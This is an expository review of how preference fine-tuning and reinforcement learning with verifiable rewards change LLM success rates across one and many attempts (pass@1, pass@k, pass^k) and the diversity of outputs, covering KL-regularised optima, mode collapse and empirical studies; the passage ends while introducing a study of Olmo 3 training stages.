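# Does preference fine-tuning trade consistency for a higher ceiling?

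## Measuring one attempt and many attempts

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, two runs on the same question can produce different answers, one right and one wrong. Almost every model in public use is trained further after its initial training on a large body of text. This further training changes how often a single run is right. It can also change how much repeated runs differ, which a single-run score cannot measure.

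### Sampling and temperature

Whoever runs the model can sharpen or flatten its token probabilities by changing the temperature, T. A token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the score the network gives that token. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. When T is near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs come out almost identical. Many evaluators also set top-p, which restricts each draw to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.95.

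The best sampling temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python programs. For a version with 679 million parameters, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best success rate on a single attempt, and 0.8 gave the best chance of at least one success in 100. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, which helps when only one of 100 has to work. The weights were the same at both temperatures, so the effect of a temperature change alone can be mistaken for an effect of training.

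Before-and-after comparisons therefore need fixed sampling settings, or settings tuned separately for each model and each number of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 for both untrained and trained models. Even with fixed settings, a different chip or numerical precision can change how a long answer continues, as El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*.

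### What further training takes in

Pretraining, the first round of training on text, produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers, raising the probability of each token in an answer given the tokens before it. In *WRIT*, for example, Gu, Han and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned small open models on 2,000 synthetic customer-service conversations to imitate the agent's side.

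In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, so that preferred answers tend to get higher scores. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it stood after SFT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. Preference fine-tuning refers to RLHF, DPO and their variants.

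Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judgement with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. In Yue and colleagues' description, the verifier returns 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is exactly correct, or if code passes its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average reward over answers that the current model produces. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model generate a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the rest of its group.

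### One success probability and three averages

Fix a model, its sampling settings, a problem and a way of checking answers. Each attempt then succeeds with some probability p, which differs from problem to problem. Writing E for the average over problems, the standard measures are:

pass@1 = E[p]

pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)^k]

pass^k = E[p^k]

The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed is p^k. When k = 1, both chances of success equal p, the success rate of a single attempt. In El Filali and Bedar's example, an agent succeeds 70% of the time, so three attempts include at least one success about 97% of the time, but all three succeed only 34.3% of the time.

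Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can run the unit tests and keep whichever program passes. Chen and colleagues credit Kulal and colleagues (2019) with using it earlier, and they supplied the estimator that most later work adopted. They also released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) later introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, which have to get the same request right every time.

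At large k, pass@k depends mostly on problems with very small p, and pass^k on problems with p close to 1. Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems that their largest Codex model solves in a single sample with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, at least one success is almost certain on the easiest problem, and the chance is 84% on the middle one and 5% on the hardest. All ten attempts succeed 35% of the time on the easiest and almost never on the other two. With a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success on the hardest rises to 39%.

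*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives how pass@k behaves as k grows large. If the distribution of p follows a power law near zero, the shortfall 1 − pass@k also shrinks as a power of k, and the exponent depends only on the near-impossible problems. For example, when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shortfall is exactly 1/(k + 1), so 100 attempts leave about one problem in a hundred unsolved.

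Yue and colleagues measure a model's ceiling, the boundary of what it can solve, by pass@k at large k. The figure has to be reported with the number of attempts, k, because an astronomically large k would let even random typing produce a correct solution, as they concede. In mathematics, a wrong argument can also reach the right number by luck, which happens more often as k grows (a program is much less likely to pass a set of unit tests by accident). Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor bounds its performance after more training.

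### Estimating the measures from a finite number of attempts

Nobody observes p directly. An evaluator could make k attempts at each problem and note whether any succeeded, which gives the right answer on average but a noisy one. The better procedure makes n attempts, with n at least k, counts the c successes, and asks what would have happened in every possible group of k attempts drawn from the n. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n, this gives:

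estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 10 attempts at a problem yield 2 successes, and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 attempts out of 10, and 56 of them include neither success. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because it requires five successes and there are only two. The evaluator repeats this for each problem and averages the results.

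Putting the observed success rate c/n straight into the definitions gives biased estimates. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67, for pass@5, while the unbiased estimate is 0.78. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, and that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. The shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, as Milletarì and Kundu explain. With 2 successes in 10, it gives 0.04 for pass^2, while the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 0.022. Both biases arise because (1 − p)^k and p^k are convex, so random error in c/n raises their average. El Filali and Bedar define pass^k as (c/n)^k, so published pass^k figures are not always comparable.

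*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the unbiased pass@k formula: the attempts must be independent draws from the model, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. If files or cached data carry over from one agent run to the next, the attempts are not independent.

When every attempt fails, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, but p may still be positive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use a standard rule of thumb that puts the 95% upper bound on p at about 3/128, or 0.023, after 128 failures in a row. The hardest of the three Codex problems above, with p of 0.005, is solvable but would produce 128 straight failures slightly more than half the time.

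### Equal averages, unequal spread

Three models could each have a pass@1 of 50% on a benchmark with two problems. The even model solves each problem half the time. The split model always solves one and never the other. The lopsided model is between them, solving one problem more often than the other.

| Model | p on the two problems | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
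| Lopsided | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Split | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The even model and the split model have the same single-attempt score. For someone who can check four answers and keep a good one, the even model is the better choice because it almost always produces at least one. The split model is better when the same task must be done correctly four times in a row, as long as the task is the problem it can solve.

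The pattern follows from the curvature of the formulas. Plotted against p, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k climbs steeply at first and then flattens out. Start with two problems at the same p, and move one up and the other down by equal amounts. Pass@1 stays where it was, but pass@k falls, because the curve is steeper on the way down than on the way up. The curve p^k bends the opposite way, flat near zero and steep near one, so the same move raises pass^k. Mathematicians know this as Jensen's inequality. For k = 2 the sizes are exact. With μ for pass@1 and Var(p) for the variance of p across problems:

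pass@2 = 1 − (1 − μ)^2 − Var(p)

pass^2 = μ^2 + Var(p)

At a fixed average success rate, uneven success probabilities lower pass@2 and raise pass^2 by the same amount. For larger k, spreading the probabilities further apart still lowers pass@k and raises pass^k, but the variance alone no longer determines by how much. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same inequality to the difference between the two measures, which is the chance that a group of attempts contains both a success and a failure. That chance matters for GRPO because a group whose answers all earn the same reward has no reward differences to compare.

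In real task sets, success rates vary from task to task, sometimes widely. One agent trained by Gu and colleagues had a pass^1 of 71% on retail tasks and a pass^4 of 47%. If it had solved every task with the same probability of 0.71, its pass^4 would have been about 25%. Because of this variation, the formula has to be applied to each task before averaging. Applying it to a benchmark's overall success rate gives the result for a set of tasks that all have that same success rate.

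### What "variance" and "diversity" refer to

On a single problem, the variance between attempts is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. p also varies between problems, with variance Var(p). When each outcome is either right or wrong, the average of p(1 − p) across problems plus Var(p) equals pass@1 × (1 − pass@1). Two models with equal pass@1 therefore have the same total variance, so the one with less variance between attempts must have more between problems. In the even model above, all 0.25 of the variance is between attempts, while in the split model it is all between problems. The claim that "training reduces variance" can therefore be true of one kind of variance and false of the other.

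The distinction also affects error bars. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 outcomes as if each came from a separate task gave a standard error of 0.025 on the average success rate. Grouping them by task gave 0.073, nearly three times as large. More attempts per task reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between attempts, but only more tasks reduce the uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark. That second uncertainty doesn't apply if the question is only about those 20 tasks.

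Training runs also vary. The order of the training data is partly random, and in reinforcement learning so are the answers the model learns from. A second run of the same recipe therefore produces a model with a somewhat different p on each problem. This variation cannot be measured by sampling from one trained model, even ten thousand times. An experiment with one run per method can show that two particular models differ, but it is less certain that the method caused the difference.

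Diversity is just as hard to define, because programs can differ in wording, method, or final answer. Chen and colleagues print eight programs that Codex wrote to test whether a number is prime. Three are correct and reach the same answers by different methods: one tries odd divisors up to the square root, one tries every smaller number, and one first rules out multiples of two and three. Three of the five failures are the same short loop, which wrongly reports that 1 is prime. Renaming the variables in that loop would change the wording but not the method or the mistake.

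Pass@k can exceed pass@1 only when some attempts at the same problem are right and others wrong. Different wording doesn't widen this gap by itself, and different methods widen it only where they change the verifier's verdict. Text overlap is a poor substitute for that verdict. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with the reference solution. Consistency among wrong answers doesn't affect the measures here either. A model that gives the same wrong number a hundred times and one that gives a hundred different wrong numbers both have p = 0 and score zero on every measure.

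### Two directions for the trade

Training could trade consistency for a higher ceiling, or the reverse. It might even out success rates across problems, so that pass@k at large k rises and pass^k falls, giving the model a higher ceiling but making it less consistent. Or it might move some problems towards certain success and others towards certain failure, which would make the model more consistent but lower its ceiling, raising pass^k and reducing pass@k at large k.

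When pass@1 rises, as developers intend, a model need not trade consistency for a higher ceiling, or the reverse. Suppose a model's chances of solving two problems rise from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.6. Its pass@4 improves from 0.94 to 0.99 and its pass^4 from 0.06 to 0.39. But pass@4 can also fall while pass@1 rises. If the chances change from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.9 and 0, pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and pass^4 from 0.03 to 0.33, while pass@4 drops from 0.64 to 0.50. Wang and colleagues see this kind of polarisation in the results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions at large k. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, on synthetic algebra problems, the trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.

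## What the training objectives do to a model's probabilities

RLHF and most RLVR recipes maximise the same kind of quantity. For a given prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E averages over answers from the model being trained. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those answers. β sets how heavily this divergence counts against the reward. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues note in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2026) that some RLVR recipes set β to zero and maximise the average reward alone.

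### The model that maximises the objective

Suppose training could set the probability of every answer freely. The best possible model would then be:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Writing out the divergence between π and π* and rearranging turns the objective into:

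J(π) = β [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. So π* alone maximises the objective, and any other model falls short by β times its KL divergence from π*. Maximising reward with a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the model towards a fixed target distribution.

In the target, the odds between two answers are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp((r(y1) − r(y2))/β), so a small reward difference can change the odds enormously. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reward difference of 0.1 with β = 0.001, a commonly used value. The better answer's odds then grow by a factor of more than 10^43.

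DPO has the same target but never trains a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This probability depends only on the difference between rewards, so Z cancels, and the probability of each recorded preference becomes a function of the language model's own probabilities. DPO adjusts those probabilities to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. With plentiful data and a flexible enough model, it reaches the same π* that RLHF would reach with a perfectly fitted reward model. With few labels, both methods can overshoot. If everyone who compared a pair chose the same answer, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, and so are the target odds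 of that answer over the other.

### When people disagree about two answers

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what this target implies when raters disagree. Let a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry reward difference is log(p/(1 − p)), so the optimum for both RLHF and DPO is:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

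If a reference model gives A and B equal probability, 60% of people prefer A, and β = 0.1, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. This is because training raises the preference odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the effect is weakest at the value used here. At β = 0.01, B's share drops below one in 10^17. At β = 0.1, the trained model would give A and B equal probability only if the reference model gave B 98% of the time.

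If A is the correct answer, the chance that ten attempts all succeed rises from 0.1% to 84%. If B is correct, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds falls from 99.9% to 16%. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem like this, in which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique but the problem needs the other. They also test the idea on mathematics problems.

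Slocum and colleagues trace the sharpening to the KL penalty, which rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, and penalizes answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Both parts have the same weight, β. Their proposed method weights the two parts separately. With an entropy weight of 1, the example above would come out at 60 to 40, in proportion to people's preferences. The sharpening happens because β is small, and removing the penalty altogether would sharpen the answer further. Whether sharpening is a fault depends on why people disagree. In HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, raters disagree 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to noise. When disagreement is noise, overweighting the majority works like taking a vote, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge.

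### Right-or-wrong rewards

With the usual RLVR rewards of 1 and 0, every correct answer gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every wrong answer gets a factor of 1. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, the optimum has success odds of e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p). The log-odds of success rise by exactly 1/β on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000:

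| Chance of success before | Chance at the optimum | At least one success in 100, before | At least one success in 100, at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.991 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.0001 | 0.89 |

A problem with p of exactly zero would stay at zero, but a language model gives every possible text some probability, so in practice it matters how small p is.

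The success probability p rises on every such problem. Pass@k and pass^k both increase with p, so the exact optimum would raise both at every k. If pass@k falls after RLVR, the cause must therefore be something other than reaching the optimum on the problems measured, such as parameters shared across all problems or training on a finite sample of answers.

GRPO also raises the log-odds of a correct answer, but by a different amount. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses a version that divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group. For a right-or-wrong reward, that deviation is at most 0.5, so the log-odds rise by roughly 2/β or more. Mroueh proves that repeated rounds of GRPO with a KL penalty settle at a higher success probability than the reference model's, as long as the reference model's is above zero. The proof leaves out clipping,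 a common way to limit the size of each update, and assumes that training can reach any distribution.

Algorithms differ more in how they weigh one problem against another. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular ones, given right-or-wrong rewards, perform gradient ascent on an increasing function of each prompt's success probability, p. The function is log p for rejection sampling, which trains on the model's own correct answers, and the arcsine of √p for GRPO. Its slope determines how much a small improvement counts. A slight increase in p from 0.01 counts 50 times as much as the same increase from 0.5 under log p, five times as much under GRPO, and the same under plain average reward. Lowering p on any problem never improves these objectives, but if one set of parameters has to serve all problems, the weights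 affect which ones lose out.

The optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so correct answers keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the base model with its wrong answers removed. In his toy example, a base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 and splits the remaining 0.50 between two wrong ones. Filtering doubles the probabilities of the correct answers to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and the output becomes less varied only because the wrong answers are gone.

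### Targets that are concentrated from the start

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimal solution to the training problem often lacks diversity. They call a target distribution diverse only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. With weak regularization and unequal rewards, the exponential in the formula puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring answer. With equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's ratios, so a correct solution that starts out 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β.

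Training concentrates probability among the good answers only when their rewards are unequal. When the rewards are equal, it preserves whatever imbalance the base model already had between them. "Mode collapse" in the paper's title therefore covers both losing diversity and failing to add it, and the equal-reward result gives no reason to expect lower pass@k than the base model's.

When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one ends up more likely. In one simulation, the initially likelier answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while the rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula makes them equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the first answer was more likely at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

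GX-Chen and colleagues show that forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), does not ensure coverage of every plausible answer when it serves as a penalty on reward, though it is often suggested for that purpose because it averages over the reference model's answers. The optimum becomes β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ is above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their relative odds again stay unchanged. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward and probability concentrates on the answers that earn it. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), accordingly describes both directions of KL as tending to concentrate probability on a single high-reward region.

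The proposed remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good answers so that they are all equally likely under the target π*. It picks an anchor z, the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model, and gives every good answer y the reward r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)). When this reward is put into the formula for π*, π_ref(y) cancels. The added reward can be small. At β = 0.01, an answer one-ninth as likely as the anchor under the reference model gets 0.022 more than r(z). The cancellation also discards the reference model's ranking of correct answers, including any low probability it gave to garbled ones, so the reward has to score garbled answers low.

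GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on a task where a 3-billion-parameter model had to output 1 or 2 at random and earned full reward for either. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one run settled on a single answer, mostly 1, which the base model already favoured. Many MARA runs produced the two about equally often. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model against a reward model and tested it on creative questions. A different reward model scored the answers at 1.45 and 1.60 for the two versions of MARA, against 1.32 for GRPO. The number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.14 and 4.62, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the base model, with standard errors of about 0.25, so only the 4.62 is much of an improvement. Diversity of meaning, measured from text embeddings, did not improve and stayed below the base model's. A third test, on generating drug-like molecules,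 gave modest gains, such as 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules instead of 6,569. These experiments measured reward and variety, not pass@k.

### Training on expected reward alone

With β at zero, any model that always answers correctly has the maximum score, whether it knows one solution or a thousand. The objective does not choose among them, so the path that training takes decides the outcome. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study that path in a simplified setting, where the model chooses directly among a list of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i and a_i its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Then:

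d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The equation multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, so a common outcome gets a larger push than an equally good rare one. Suppose a model starts with 30% on one correct answer, 20% on another and 50% on a wrong one. The first then accounts for 60% of the correct attempts. If the model follows the equation until 99% of attempts succeed, that share rises to about 83%, and at 99.9% success it is about 93%. Under the KL-penalised optimum it would have stayed at 60%. In this example the gap keeps widening, but the drift slows because the advantage of both correct answers equals the failure rate, which shrinks towards zero. Sinha and colleagues instead describe exponential divergence and inevitable collapse.

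Real training also breaks exact ties, because it samples its answers. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) consider several equally good choices and one bad one. They prove that without a KL penalty, both GRPO and REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, end up on a single good choice with probability 1 if the steps are small enough. Whichever good choice happens to be sampled more often early on gains probability, so it is then sampled even more often.

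In the simplified setting, a KL penalty counters this pressure more fully than Sinha and colleagues maintain. They hold that it only opposes the pressure and softens its effects, but Dang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE with the penalty converges to the good choices in their original proportions. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, ran GRPO on a toy problem with 100 actions and two separate rewarded regions. GRPO covered both regions at every positive β they tried.

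Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's estimated probability to remove the advantage of common outcomes. They estimate that probability from the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. In their simplified setting, training then leaves the probabilities unchanged once they are proportional to reward. They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each question has a known, finite set of valid hypotheses. The share of valid hypotheses that the trained model produced rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional reconstruction, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean programs. The estimate requires a reasonably large group, and groups of four recovered only 18% on causal graphs. The method also requires outcomes that a program can tell apart. If the outcome of a mathematics problem is its final number, two different arguments for that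 number count as one outcome, and the method does nothing to keep both.

### Networks that miss the optimum

Both the GRPO baselines on HypoSpace and the runs that settled on a single digit had a KL penalty. Any run that settled on 2 had certainly missed the optimum, because the optimum never favours the correct answer that the base model gives less often. The formulas for π* assume that training can set each answer's probability independently, uses exact averages over all possible answers and continues to convergence. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt and learns from a few sampled answers to each, which may never include a rare correct one. Nicolicioiu and colleagues add that developers rarely train to convergence.

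Dymetman works out what can happen when the network cannot represent the target. In a version of his toy example, the network can represent only two models. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three correct answers in their original proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With his numbers, the varied model scores higher on the objective when β is above about 0.064, and the concentrated one scores higher below that. A weaker penalty (lower β) brings the ideal target closer to the filtered model, but here it makes training end further from the filtered model.

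Kruszewski and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence. Training with a KL penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which penalises putting probability on answers the target excludes far more than leaving out answers it contains. GX-Chen and colleagues hold that the direction matters only when a model is too restricted to match its target, and that a flexible model can come close to the target with either direction. The two positions are compatible if real networks are too restricted to match their targets, which is an empirical question.

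Even then, losing some correct answers does not by itself lower pass@k on the same problem. Dymetman's concentrated model succeeds more often than the varied one, so it also does better over many attempts. Any drop in pass@k has to appear on other problems, where only the abandoned method works. Nicolicioiu and colleagues built such a case with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. Unlike training with right-or-wrong rewards, self-distillation can, at its optimum, widen the gap in probability between two correct answers. They trained a model to find paths through graphs that had several valid routes, some shorter than others. It did well on similar graphs and on larger ones, but it solved none of the test graphs in which they had removed links from some routes.

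## How RLHF and DPO change the variety of open-ended answers

A request for a summary, a story or an opinion has many acceptable answers, and no verifier can mark them right or wrong, so researchers sample several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they differ. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), and later studies reuse its measures.

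The experiment fine-tuned LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. One version had only SFT, and another had SFT followed by RLHF. In a third setup, best-of-16, the SFT model generated 16 summaries of each post and the reward model selected the highest-scoring one. Best-of-16 uses the same kind of reward model as RLHF but doesn't change the SFT model's weights, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of the training.

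To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. Syntactic diversity counts the distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. For semantic diversity, a network turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of summaries. For logical diversity, a classifier judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the score rises with contradictions and falls with implications.

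RLHF summaries of the same post had much lower syntactic and semantic diversity than SFT summaries. Kirk and colleagues also pooled one summary from each post to test whether a model writes the same way regardless of the input. RLHF lowered diversity only slightly across these pooled summaries. Best-of-16 matched or exceeded SFT on the pooled syntactic and semantic measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain RLHF's small loss on them. Logical diversity barely differed between the methods.

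The RLHF summaries were less varied but better. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated them above SFT summaries both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the models had not trained on. Best-of-16 did better still. Kirk and colleagues describe the result as a trade between generalisation and diversity. The summaries support that description if generalisation means absolute quality on unfamiliar inputs, but all three methods lost about the same amount of quality going from Reddit to news. RLHF held up better than SFT only in a separate instruction-following experiment, which tested the models on requests with several steps. RLHF and SFT did not differ meaningfully on the diversity measures in that experiment, perhaps because the measures suit short texts and the RLHF answers were longer. So if generalisation means losing less quality on unfamiliar inputs, the gain in generalisation and the loss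 of diversity come from different tasks.

Kirk and colleagues also found that raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, lowered both the quality of summaries and the diversity among summaries of the same post. This was unexpected because the optimum of the RLHF objective approaches the SFT model as β grows, so a large enough β should restore the SFT model's variety. The result suggests that their training runs ended some way from the optimum.

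Newer models show the same drop in variety from SFT to RLHF. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the average similarity among ten summaries of a Reddit post. It rose from 0.54 to 0.70 on Google's Gemma-2B and from 0.54 to 0.76 on Gemma-7B. On general instructions, where Kirk and colleagues had found no such drop, similarity on Gemma-2B rose from 0.68 to 0.77. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, also found that RLHF reduced diversity in most of their settings.

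### Six training methods, four sets of data

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared SFT with five preference methods: PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kirk and colleagues used for RLHF. GRPO here learns from a reward model instead of a verifier. The other three methods train on a fixed dataset. KTO uses single answers marked desirable or undesirable, and ORPO combines imitation and preference training in one step, without a reference model.

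The diversity experiment measured how varied Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of news articles were. In the first three rows below, the human preferences came from Reddit summaries, and only the SFT data changed. For the last row, the larger Llama 3.3 70B wrote new summaries of news articles. SFT trained the 8B model to imitate them, and the preference data labeled them as better than the originals. Each cell gives semantic diversity, then logical diversity.

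| SFT data | SFT only | PPO | GRPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.46 / 1.08 | 0.21 / 1.07 | 0.35 / 1.08 | 0.24 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 1.07 | 0.32 / 1.01 |
| News | 0.30 / 1.10 | 0.31 / 1.10 | 0.31 / 1.10 | 0.30 / 1.10 | 0.30 / 1.10 | 0.30 / 1.10 |
| Reddit and news | 0.31 / 1.10 | 0.25 / 1.07 | 0.30 / 1.09 | 0.21 / 1.05 | 0.31 / 1.10 | 0.31 / 1.10 |
| Written by the larger model | 0.07 / 0.88 | 0.22 / 0.93 | 0.25 / 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.89 | 0.07 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.89 |

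With Reddit data throughout, PPO and DPO roughly halved semantic diversity, while KTO barely changed it. After SFT on news, none of the five methods changed it by more than 0.01. Diversity was lowest when the model was trained to imitate the larger model, even after SFT alone. PPO and GRPO ended with more diversity than SFT in that setting. Karouzos and colleagues suggest this is because both learn from the model's own answers under a KL penalty. But PPO also learned from its own answers with Reddit data throughout, where it had the lowest diversity of all six methods. The data a model imitates seems to matter at least as much here as the preference algorithm, though the evidence covers one model and one task.

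The models that learned from the larger model also reproduced its stock phrasing. After DPO on this data, about 10% of summaries followed a template that opened with "The article discusses" and then said what the author argued or advised. The larger model used the template at about the same rate, while human-written summaries used it about 0.2% of the time. An AI judge still preferred these models' summaries, choosing the SFT model's over human-written ones 83% of the time, compared with 36% for SFT on Reddit data.

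### Why logical diversity hardly moves

Semantic diversity in the table ranges from 0.07 to 0.46, and logical diversity only from 0.88 to 1.10. The narrow range follows largely from the definition. The classifier reads pairs of sentences drawn from the sampled summaries, and the score is:

logical diversity = 1 − average(probability of implication − probability of contradiction)

A pair of sentences that neither imply nor contradict each other contributes 1. Many pairs are like this, because the sentences in a summary usually report different facts. If a model wrote the same four-sentence summary 16 times, with a separate fact in each sentence, two sentences drawn at random would match about a quarter of the time. Logical diversity would then be about 0.75, even though semantic diversity would be zero. The score seldom rises far above 1, because accurate summaries of one article rarely contradict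 each other.

Embeddings also reflect phrasing and structure, so a shared template can lower semantic diversity without changing which facts contradict each other. A steady logical score, like those in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, is therefore weak evidence that a model still makes different points in different summaries. Karouzos and colleagues point out that fewer contradictions may also be an improvement in news summaries.

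### Losses at each stage of training

Both experiments compare preference-tuned models with SFT models, which already differ from the base model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, contested questions, mathematics and code.

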